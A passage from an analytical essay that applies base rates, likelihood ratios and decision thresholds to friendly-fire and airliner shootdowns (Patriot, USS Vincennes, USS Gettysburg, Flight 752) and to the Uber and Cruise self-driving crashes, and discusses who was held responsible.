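Suppose Patriot's computer recognised every real missile and mislabelled a friendly aircraft as a missile only once in 10,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties, it would mislabel about four aircraft and correctly label the nine real missiles. The odds that a labelled target was a missile would therefore be only about 2 to 1, even though the label's likelihood ratio would be 10,000. For 99 per cent of the labels to be right, the computer could mislabel a friendly aircraft only once in about 450,000 sorties.

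Odds of 2 to 1 that the target is a missile rather than a jet might still justify firing. If a missile that got through would probably kill more people than a jet carries, the threshold for firing is below 1 to 1. The base rate alone therefore doesn't show that the Army was wrong to have its crews act on the label.

Patriot crews should not have trusted every missile label equally. Of the ten targets they engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles and one was the F/A-18. The only target they are known to have engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew that judged the anti-radiation label by Patriot's overall record would have trusted it far too much.

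The Board counted the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions because each battery that tracks a flight has its own chance of mislabelling it. Multiplying 41,000 sorties by about 60 batteries gives 2.46 million pairings. The actual number of pairings was lower, since no aircraft flew past every battery, but each pairing could produce many observations because a radar updates each track many times.

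If the computer made one error in a million observations, and the errors were independent, 2.46 million observations would produce an average of about 2.5 false missiles, with a 91 per cent chance of at least one. Yet a trial with 10,000 friendly tracks would have a 99 per cent chance of revealing no errors. The Army's tests did reveal misclassifications, so Patriot's error rate in those conditions was presumably much higher than one in a million.

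### The Vincennes: ten airliners to one F-14

The US Department of Defense listed ten civilian flights scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July 1988. It also listed eight F-14 patrols from there in the previous eight days, an average of one a day. On these figures, the prior odds were 10 to 1 that an aircraft leaving the airfield was an airliner rather than an F-14. To reach odds of 8 to 1 in favour of an F-14, the crew needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 80.

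The table shows how the supposed Mode II code, the silence and the reported descent could have supplied it. The percentages are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Evidence | Chance if an F-14 | Chance if an airliner | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an F-14 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 10 |
| Operator reports the Mode II code | 60% | 3% | 20 | 2 to 1 |
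| No reply to the warnings | 90% | 45% | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Operator reports a descent | 50% | 10% | 5 | 20 to 1 |

The silence should get a low ratio. The US command in the Gulf had told ships not to expect Iranians or airliners to answer on the military distress frequency, so silence there did almost nothing to distinguish an Iranian military aircraft from an airliner. Only the calls on the international frequency could help, and a busy airline pilot might miss those too.

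Some of the other evidence deserved hardly any weight. By 0654Z the Vincennes was only a mile from the centre line of the airway, so an airliner on its normal route would have headed straight for the ship, as this aircraft did. Admiral Crowe nevertheless stressed the heading. The takeoff from Bandar Abbas was equally uninformative, since both military and civilian aircraft used the field.

Altitude could have been much more useful. Rear Admiral Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators of a lack of hostile intent. If a steady climb were five times as likely from an airliner as from an attacking F-14, a correct report of the climb would have cut the odds that the aircraft was an attacking F-14 from 4 to 1 to less than even.

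### Reports that depend on one another

The table multiplies the ratios, which is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. The descent report probably did not deserve a ratio of 5 once the crew had heard that the aircraft was an F-14. An operator who expects an attack may report a dive whether or not there is one. If he would report a dive 50 per cent of the time with a real F-14 and 40 per cent of the time with an airliner, the ratio is only 1.25. The final odds are then 5 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, so they no longer reach the threshold of 8 to 1.

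The error grows with every person who repeats a report. Three other crew members supported the tactical information coordinator's account of a descent. Treating all four as independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would multiply the odds by 625, to 2,500 to 1. But if the other three had heard the coordinator and believed him, their support added no evidence.

Fogarty's list of 16 grounds for Captain Rogers's decision has the same weakness. Four of them are largely one observation about the aircraft's approach: it was on a collision bearing, its range was closing, it seemed to veer towards the Montgomery, and it seemed to be manoeuvring to attack. Another is the Stark incident, which was a reason to fear missing a real attack but was not evidence about this aircraft.

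### Which base rate?

The figure of ten flights is uncertain. The schedule lists each destination separately, and several entries share a flight number and departure time. There are only six flight numbers, so there may have been only six take-offs.

The time of day makes a bigger difference. Flight 655 was the only airliner scheduled to leave before 0910Z, while six of the eight F-14 patrols had flown between 0500Z and 0900Z. For a morning take-off, the prior odds were therefore only about 4 to 3 in favour of an airliner. A patrol had begun at about 0700Z on each of the previous two days, so a take-off at 0647Z fitted an F-14 reasonably well.

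Multiplying these odds by the invented ratios for the code and the silence alone gives odds of 30 to 1 that the aircraft was an F-14, well above the threshold. The method therefore can't show that Rogers was wrong to fire on the information he had. It does suggest that the code was crucial, because the silence alone would have left the odds at 1.5 to 1 using the morning base rate and 1 to 5 using the daily one. Crowe, however, had argued that the false code was not a critical error, since an attacker might send a civil code or none.

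He argued from a different starting point, writing that Rogers could suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came. This amounts to starting with high odds of an attack and requiring evidence to lower them. The gun battle did make an attack more likely, because Iranian fighters had flown during the battle in April. But presuming hostility ignores how many airliners use the same airfield, and an airliner crew that doesn't know it is under suspicion has little chance of clearing itself.

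Radio challenges give another misleading base rate. In the previous month, US ships had challenged more than 60 Iranian military aircraft for every airliner. But ships tend to challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. A crew that started from these odds and then raised them because an aircraft approached suspiciously would count the same evidence twice.

Even if the aircraft had been an F-14, it might not have been attacking. The investigation records no attack on a US ship by any of the eight patrols. If only half of the F-14s that approached during a gun battle meant to attack, the odds that the aircraft was an F-14 rather than an airliner would have to exceed about 17 to 1, instead of 8 to 1, for firing to be the better choice.

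### The Stark and the cost of waiting

A crew can also rely too much on base rates. According to *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, a post on MiGFlug's company blog, Iraqi aircraft flew down the Gulf on most nights to hunt tankers carrying Iranian oil. Another such flight on 17 May 1987 was not alarming. The US Naval Institute writes that an AWACS radar aircraft warned the Stark of an approaching Iraqi Mirage fighter at 8 p.m. local time.

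The Stark's crew did not defend the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have protected the ship without it having to "absorb the first hit". Investigators charged Captain Glenn Brindel with "laxness", and the Navy allowed him and his weapons officer to resign.

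The low base rate of attacks was a good reason not to shoot at every Iraqi jet, but it didn't rule out milder precautions, because each possible response has its own threshold. If turning the ship and preparing its defences does a thousandth of the harm of a missed attack, a captain should do both as soon as the odds of an attack exceed 1 to 1,000. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* said the expected charge was negligence, because the ship had not taken proper evasive action. Such action would have done very little harm if the jet had flown past.

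The attack on the Stark was also a poor guide to the decision on the Vincennes. In 1987 the Stark's crew had been told that the aircraft was Iraqi and military, so the main question was what it intended to do. Shooting it down by mistake would have killed its small crew and caused a quarrel with Iraq. In 1988 the question was whether the aircraft was military, and a mistake could kill everyone on an airliner. The threshold for firing should have been far higher, but US commanders had concluded from the Stark that ships did not have to wait for the first shot.

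### Why a weapon should usually wait and a car should usually brake

A missile that hits the wrong aircraft does irreversible harm, and waiting often brings better evidence. The Tornado would soon have changed course, and Flight 655 would have kept climbing. Waiting adds little risk as long as the crew can still defend itself later.

That default fails when the danger is real and there is little time to stop it, as with a ballistic missile about to land. It also fails if the crew learns nothing while it waits. On the Vincennes, another ten seconds would have helped only if somebody had used them to check the aircraft's altitude.

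A moving car can't wait in the same way, because it keeps approaching the hazard if it does nothing. Braking gives it more time, and it can release the brakes as soon as the danger proves false. If a needless hard stop does a fiftieth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, the car should brake once the odds of a collision exceed 1 to 50, a probability of about 2 per cent.

Braking early is also gentler. To stop before reaching Herzberg, Uber's car needed an average deceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared when it was 3.9 seconds away, 4.3 at 2.5 seconds and more than 8 at 1.2 seconds. Braking at 3.9 seconds would have been a mild false alarm if she had stopped walking. Because the software did not brake until a collision was certain, the car needed emergency braking, which Uber's one-second delay then suppressed.

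Needless braking can still be dangerous if a lorry is following too closely, the road is icy, or the car stops on a railway crossing. The NTSB counted 25 rear-end collisions among Uber's test cars, but these cannot be used to set *F* because nobody has published how many followed needless braking.

Engineers may also misjudge the balance because they see false alarms far more often than misses. At odds of 1 to 50, a car would brake needlessly 50 times for every collision it prevented. A test team would see needless stops every week, but might drive for years before a miss killed somebody.

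### Limits of the method

The calculations for the Vincennes depend on likelihood ratios that nobody knows and a base rate that changes from hour to hour. They are mainly useful for showing which evidence mattered most and which evidence people may have counted twice.

The harms on each side are also disputed. A count of deaths treats a sailor and an airline passenger alike, but the rules of engagement made defending the ship a captain's primary responsibility. A captain who gave his crew's lives three times the weight of strangers' lives would lower the threshold from 8 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. A hit might also have killed far more than 37 people, which would lower the threshold, or the ship's other defences might have stopped the missile, which would raise it.

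Nobody could do this arithmetic in the four minutes Rogers had, so designers and commanders have to do most of it beforehand, when they set classification criteria, standing orders and braking limits. But the figures they use can quickly go out of date. At Bandar Abbas, the odds changed when the F-14s arrived on 25 June, and again when the shooting began on 3 July.

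## Who was held responsible?

The operator of Uber's car was the only person convicted of a crime in the three cases. The US government paid the families of Flight 655's passengers while maintaining that it had no legal duty to do so. The published findings on Patriot blamed procedures, training and equipment, and named no soldier.

### The officers of the Vincennes

Rear Admiral Fogarty recommended that the Navy take no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. The Los Angeles Times reported in *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster* that a Navy board had considered and rejected action against officers as senior as Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander who approved the engagement.

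General Crist made one exception, for Lustig, the officer who had told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was descending. On 5 August 1988 he issued Lustig a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. The letter was "non-punitive", meaning it was private and stayed out of Lustig's service record.

Admiral Crowe advised against even this, because he did not consider Lustig culpable and thought the publicity made a private letter impossible. Defense Secretary Carlucci withdrew the censure on 19 August and told reporters that after so much publicity "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter" (Los Angeles Times). The publicity was a reason to spare Lustig embarrassment, but it has no bearing on whether he deserved the criticism.

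Rogers's defence rested on what Lustig had told him, and Lustig's on what two petty officers had told him. Crowe argued that senior officers in a battle must trust their crews. Fogarty thought that stress might have distorted the petty officers' reports. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, because its boats had started the gunfight and it had let an airliner take off towards the fighting.

The men who reached these conclusions were insiders. Fogarty worked on Crist's staff, and Crist's command was responsible for the order that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Crowe acknowledged that the investigation had not focused on the decision to send an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, the Secretary of Defense approved that deployment over the objection of the Navy's most senior officer.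 Carlucci was Secretary at the time, so the inquiry he later closed had left his own decision largely unexamined.

Rogers received the Legion of Merit when he gave up command of the ship in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* reports that the accompanying letter praised his handling of the gunboats and did not mention the airliner. Lustig received two commendation medals, one of them for "heroic achievement" in the same gunfight. The Lockerbie Case's *"Exceptionally meritorious conduct" by USS Vincennes officers* (2015) reproduces a Washington Post report in which Navy officials said the awards covered the men's whole tours on the ship. Some other captains in the Gulf thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the danger.

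### Iran's case and the settlement

Within days of the shootdown, President Reagan offered the families *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without accepting that it owes them. At a briefing on 11 July, an official said that families from a friendly country would normally apply individually and describe their circumstances, but that the government might set a flat amount for a country without friendly relations (Reagan Library, 1988).

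A year after the Vincennes shot down the Iran Air airliner, the United States offered $250,000 for each victim who had worked full time and $100,000 for each of the others, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Iraq had just agreed to pay $27.3 million for the 37 sailors killed on the USS Stark, or about $740,000 each. The United States refused to pay Iran Air for the aircraft because Iran's government owned the airline.

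Iran had already taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. According to the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran applied on 17 May 1989, claiming that the United States had violated the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation and the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against aircraft. The United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The two governments began negotiating before the court could hear that objection and settled the case in February 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the shootdown was unlawful.

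Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* gives the rates as $300,000 for a wage earner and $150,000 for anyone else. These rates produce exactly $61.8 million if 164 victims were wage earners and 84 were not. At the 1989 rates, their families would have received $49.4 million. The final sum was 25 per cent higher, but American prices rose by about as much over the seven years the families waited, so they gained almost nothing in real terms.

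The two governments disagreed about the purpose of the other $70 million. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) records that $15 million went to an account used to pay American claimants and $55 million to an account of Iran's central bank in New York. US officials said this money settled banking disputes. Iran's state news agency said $30 million of the settlement was for the aircraft, but the US officials denied this. The agreements do not divide the $70 million between claims. Three members of the tribunal added a note that the "greater part" of the whole payment was for the airliner case. Since $61.8 million is less than half of the total, the note could be true only if some of the $70 million was also for that case.

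In return, Iran gave up all claims over the shootdown and agreed to protect the United States against any it might still bring. The agreement mentions that the United States had expressed "deep regret" over the deaths, but it contains no admission of fault and bars either side from treating it as a legal precedent.

Relatives of the victims also sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and the court extended this protection to the manufacturers. The courts therefore did not consider whether the design of Aegis had contributed to the deaths.

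### Patriot: inquiries without culprits

At first, the allies blamed each other for the loss of the Tornado, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004). The RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that eight factors on both sides had contributed, and Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

The Board made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added three. He wanted a controller to test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and a cockpit warning in the Tornado that would cover every kind of IFF failure. Either measure might have saved the crew. But Britain had no authority over Patriot's software or training. The Ministry of Defence's only published recommendations concerning the American side were that US investigators receive the full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

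US Central Command reportedly found that someone had violated procedures before the launch that killed Nathan White, but neither the Ministry's summary nor press accounts of Central Command's findings mention any punishment. The US military did punish people for other friendly-fire deaths. After an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed and killed four Canadian soldiers in 2002, a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. The crew that shot down the Tornado had obeyed its orders, whereas Schmidt, according to the US Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order".

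White's father, Dennis, a former military pilot, told The Daily Universe's *Casualty of War* that he could not fault the soldiers, since the missiles were there to protect them, but that Patriot should be able to recognise friendly aircraft. Navy officials told him about his son's last radio call, but the Army kept its own investigation secret for much longer, as CBS-11 News (2004) complained. In Britain, the public summary on the Tornado appeared after almost 14 months. Other British families waited longer. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that it took 28 months to complete an inquiry into the deaths of two soldiers in a tank near Basra, three days after the loss of the Tornado.

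Bereaved relatives of American service members have few legal ways to make the government or a manufacturer answer for a death. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), they generally cannot sue the government over deaths connected with military service. They can sue a manufacturer, and the AI Incident Database lists a Reuters story about a woman who sued Raytheon over a friendly-fire death in Iraq. But in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military manufacturer is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about. Much of a manufacturer's legal defence is therefore showing that the weapon worked as designed.

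### Uber: one conviction

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Arizona's Yavapai County, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She had taken over the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had a conflict of interest. Polk did not explain her reasoning in the letter, and she asked the police to investigate further what Rafaela Vasquez could have seen.

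The case then returned to Maricopa County, where a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She initially pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea avoided a trial, so no jury heard evidence about how far Uber's design and supervision had contributed to the crash.

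The NTSB (2019) could not punish anyone, but it made six recommendations. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish its safety management system. Uber instead agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora.

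The other two recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The NTSB wanted it to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary reports were the quickest way to promote safety and openness.

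This is a reasonable objection to grading driving software, which is hard to measure, but it is less convincing for the safeguards that failed in Tempe. A regulator does not need an industry consensus to ask whether a company checks that its operators are watching the road, and the NTSB had specifically mentioned operator monitoring.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for outcomes like Vasquez's. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Many people blamed the plant's operators for not realising that a valve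 was stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only whether the system had sent the valve a command to close.

Her idea is that the blame falls mainly on the nearest human, and that this person had little control over what happened. The first claim is largely true of Vasquez, since prosecutors charged her and nobody at Uber, although the NTSB also criticised the company at length. The second is only partly true. Vasquez did not choose the braking rules or the one-person crew, and the car gave her no useful warning. But she could have braked at any time, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. She also chose to watch television on her phone at work. It is unfair that she alone was charged, but she was still partly to blame.

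The Vincennes case doesn't fit Elish's idea of a crumple zone well. As Elish would predict, officials attributed the shootdown to human error and cleared Aegis, but they also excused the humans. Lustig, who was under censure for two weeks, came closest to being a crumple zone. He had more control than the people in Elish's examples, because a panel in front of him showed the correct altitude.

The Patriot crews had less control than Lustig or Vasquez. They had at most a minute to respond to a wrong label that they had been trained to trust. The RAF Board criticised the software's criteria, the doctrine and the training rather than placing much of the blame on the crews, so blame does not always fall on the nearest human.

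Some of the blame went to the pilots of Flight 655, Herzberg and, wrongly, the Tornado's crew. Elish's idea does not cover them because they were not operating the systems. The pilots' silence and Herzberg's crossing did play a part, but none of these people could control how the system classified them or give their own account.

### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry, that nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He called this a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

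Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers a weapon that chooses its own targets, in ways nobody can fully predict, and wrongly kills people. Neither its programmers nor the commander who deployed it chose the target, and the programmers may have warned the military that it would sometimes err. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical if none of the three can fairly be held responsible.

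Critics reply that he looks for responsibility too close to the moment of firing. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a commander who decides to use a weapon in particular circumstances remains accountable for that decision. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argued that those in the chain of command who set the conditions in which the weapon acts can share responsibility. Others can judge a commander's choice to send an unpredictable weapon into crowded airspace, even if he could not have known which aircraft it would hit.

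The Vincennes case gives Sparrow little direct support, because a man chose the target and turned the key. It is also awkward for his critics, because the Navy held nobody responsible even though the person behind every decision could be identified. If a captain can be excused because he trusted his officers, a future commander could be excused because he trusted a machine, which he could not question as the captain could have questioned Lustig.

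The Uber case supports the critics' view that someone could be held responsible. Investigators traced the braking delay, the removal of the second operator and the lack of supervision to decisions by the company. It could be held responsible for those decisions even if nobody could have predicted how the software would label Herzberg. The gap in responsibility appeared later, when a prosecutor decided not to charge the company.

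The Tornado shootdown is closer to Sparrow's scenario, because a computer labelled the aircraft and the crew had little time to question the label. But his argument depends on the error being unpredictable, and the Army's tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. The people who kept the broad criteria and taught crews to trust the label could fairly have been asked to explain those decisions.

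Responsibility for the F/A-18 shootdown is harder to assign. If radar interference created the false missile track, perhaps no designer foresaw that fault. But crews had reported false tracks before the invasion, and commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The commanders could have been held responsible for that decision even if they did not know what caused the tracks.

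## Have similar errors happened since the remedies?

Similar errors have happened since the remedies. An Iranian air-defence unit shot down an airliner in January 2020, a driverless car in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the road in October 2023, and a US Navy cruiser shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. Only the loss of the jet directly tests an earlier remedy, because the US Navy had changed its training after the Vincennes case. Iran's forces and Cruise, the company that ran the car, never had to adopt the changes the US military or Uber had made, so their cases show how widely other organisations had learned from the earlier errors.

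### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 two missiles hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq, and it expected retaliation. According to Binnie (2020), the unit that shot down the airliner belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and used a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle.

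In a factual report that July, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization traced the shootdown to the unit's radar. DW reported that someone had failed to follow the alignment procedure, which left a "107-degree error". A mobile radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, so its crew must set which way is north. If that setting is off by 107 degrees, everything on the display is rotated around the vehicle by that angle. Distances from the vehicle, heights and speeds stay correct, but an aircraft 10 kilometres away appears about 16 kilometres from its true position (2 × 10 × sin 53.5°), and its course is wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner on a normal departure route can then appear to be approaching from somewhere no airliner would be. The missiles still hit, presumably because a Tor-M1 carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle, so both shared the error.

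The mistake therefore began with sensing, whereas the radars in the Gulf and Kuwait had measured Flight 655 and the Tornado correctly. But a wrong direction is not enough to identify an aircraft as hostile. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, said the air-defence operator made that identification by mistake, according to Ukrinform's *Iran releases final report on Ukrainian plane crash*.

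By the Iranian account, the operator announced the target over his communications network, but the message never reached the coordination centre that had to approve a launch. He fired without an order, against his procedures. The US Air Force had imposed a similar approval rule on Patriot after its second shootdown in 2003. The rule already existed in Tehran, but it could protect the airliner only if the operator held fire when he got no reply.

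Other governments did not accept this account as complete. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, objected that the final report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions about what truly happened", according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). A senior Ukrainian official had already told the news agency AFP that the misalignment explanation was "not particularly credible", because Iran had changed its account too often (SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*). Iran had denied for three days that it had shot the plane down.

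The misalignment may well be real, but it leaves much unexplained. It would have shifted every aircraft on the display by the same angle, so the crew could have discovered the error by checking one known flight against an air traffic controller's screen. A wrong bearing also doesn't explain why the operator took a climbing airliner for a threat, since its height and speed would still have been right. Iran was also investigating its own forces, as the US military had in 1988, and an explanation that starts with one crew's mistake puts less blame on the commanders who let airliners fly past batteries on alert.

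The Tor-M1 crew lacked much the same safeguard as the Patriot battery in Kuwait in 2003, which had no data link and relied only on its own radar. A second radar's track of the airliner, or a link to civil air traffic control, would have contradicted the Tor-M1's display.

### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's group. One missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

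Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser, but it had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service and sensor networks that the Vincennes lacked, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission*. The Navy's heavily redacted investigation, published in December 2025, found that much of this equipment had been unreliable for weeks.

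The worst trouble was with IFF. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent faults. The screens sometimes showed old replies or failed to show replies in Mode 5, the successor to Mode IV. The system also sometimes failed to match replies to the tracks in a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The Defense Science Board had complained in 2005 about both Mode IV and the matching of tracks. By 2024 the Navy had a new IFF mode and far better networks, but the new mode was little help when the crew's screens didn't show the replies.

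Link 16, the radio network that jets use to transmit their own position and identity, should have been a second safeguard. It had also deteriorated, and that evening it failed for about three hours.

A new shift took over the combat information centre while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The published accounts do not explain how the jets were then identified as missiles.

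A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the crew's ignorance of the fault mattered. Suppose the equipment normally marks 98 of every 100 friendly jets as friendly and never marks a missile that way. A missing mark is then 50 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly jet (1 ÷ 0.02). If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the ratio drops to 2 (1 ÷ 0.5). Operators who thought the system was working would therefore treat a missing mark as 25 times stronger evidence than it was. The belief that every jet had landed made this worse by removing the main innocent explanation for the tracks.

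Other sources of information were weaker than usual. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Like the Tornado, the jets were on their way back, and they were approaching the carrier to land. They were therefore flying towards the ships the cruiser was defending, much as a missile would.

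Planning and training had left the crew poorly prepared for this. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Not every unit involved received the plan for defending the carrier's aircraft. When commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to object. A member of the group's staff told investigators that joint training had meant checking events off a list, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

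U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing factors: too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The Navy had tried to teach this habit through team training after the Vincennes, so that remedy had either failed or lapsed on the Gettysburg. AP reports that the investigation also faulted sailors in the combat information centre for relying too much on technology, which was Hawley's complaint about the Patriot crews.

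The investigators judged Hodges more severely than Fogarty had judged Captain Rogers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information "available" to the captain. Fogarty had cleared Rogers based on the information "presented" to him. A captain judged on what was available can't rely on a false report when the correct figure is on a console a few feet away. But the investigators also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond Hodges's control, had limited his options, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

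Even after the launch, the group was slow to react. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have ordered the ship to cease fire, did not do so for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so an order after that could have protected only the third jet. The crew of the second jet watched the missile's motor burn out before it missed them, but AP reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact.

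Hodges left the ship at the end of January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, but a successor always "relieves" an outgoing captain, and *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) says he had finished his tour. The Navy says it took action against all the operators involved but has not published what it did.

This case only partly fits the explanation that sound logic acted on a wrong label. IFF did not work as its designers intended, and a Navy officer told reporters that the same software problem affected other types of ship. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis. But the Navy's investigators did not consider the bad data a sufficient excuse, because the captain could have found out that the equipment was faulty and allowed for it.

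### The Cruise robotaxi

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran into her, stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived. This time, the car misidentified the type of collision rather than the type of object.

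Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In an appendix, the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data. Cruise had hired both firms and redacted much of the technical detail.

| Seconds before or after the car hit her | Event | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the car's lane | 18.4 mph |
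| 0.25 before | The car starts to brake and steer away | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | The car moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 after | The car detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins an immediate stop | – |
| 8.8 after | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The software correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her until the Nissan hit her. It then repeatedly lost track of her as she tumbled, and last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the self-driving car reached her. Exponent calculated that, to avoid touching her, the self-driving car would have had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane. It thought that a human driver probably could not have done so either.

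A separate program that detected collisions then chose the car's response, based on the type of object and which side of the car had been hit. The type caused no trouble, because the program treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. This avoided the problem that changing labels had caused in Uber's software.

However, the program used the object's tracked position just before the impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying close to the front of the car, where the lidar could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The program therefore placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but its response to this supposed side impact was milder, and it pulled over to the outermost lane.

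The car was already in the outermost lane, so with a correct map it should have stayed there. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. This error and the one about the collision together caused the car to move.

The car stopped again because it diagnosed a fault in itself, not because it had recognised a person. Her body was holding the car back, and one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software interpreted as a fault. The sensors briefly detected her legs under the car, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

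Exponent found no evidence of faulty hardware or software that could have contributed to the accident. In that narrow sense, Cruise's car worked as designed, as Uber's had. Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible, since a stopped car blocks traffic and may be hit from behind. But the rule for pulling over let the car drive off after hitting what it treated as a person, without first establishing where that person was. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a few minutes, so under the threshold rule even a very small chance that someone was under the car was reason enough to stay put.

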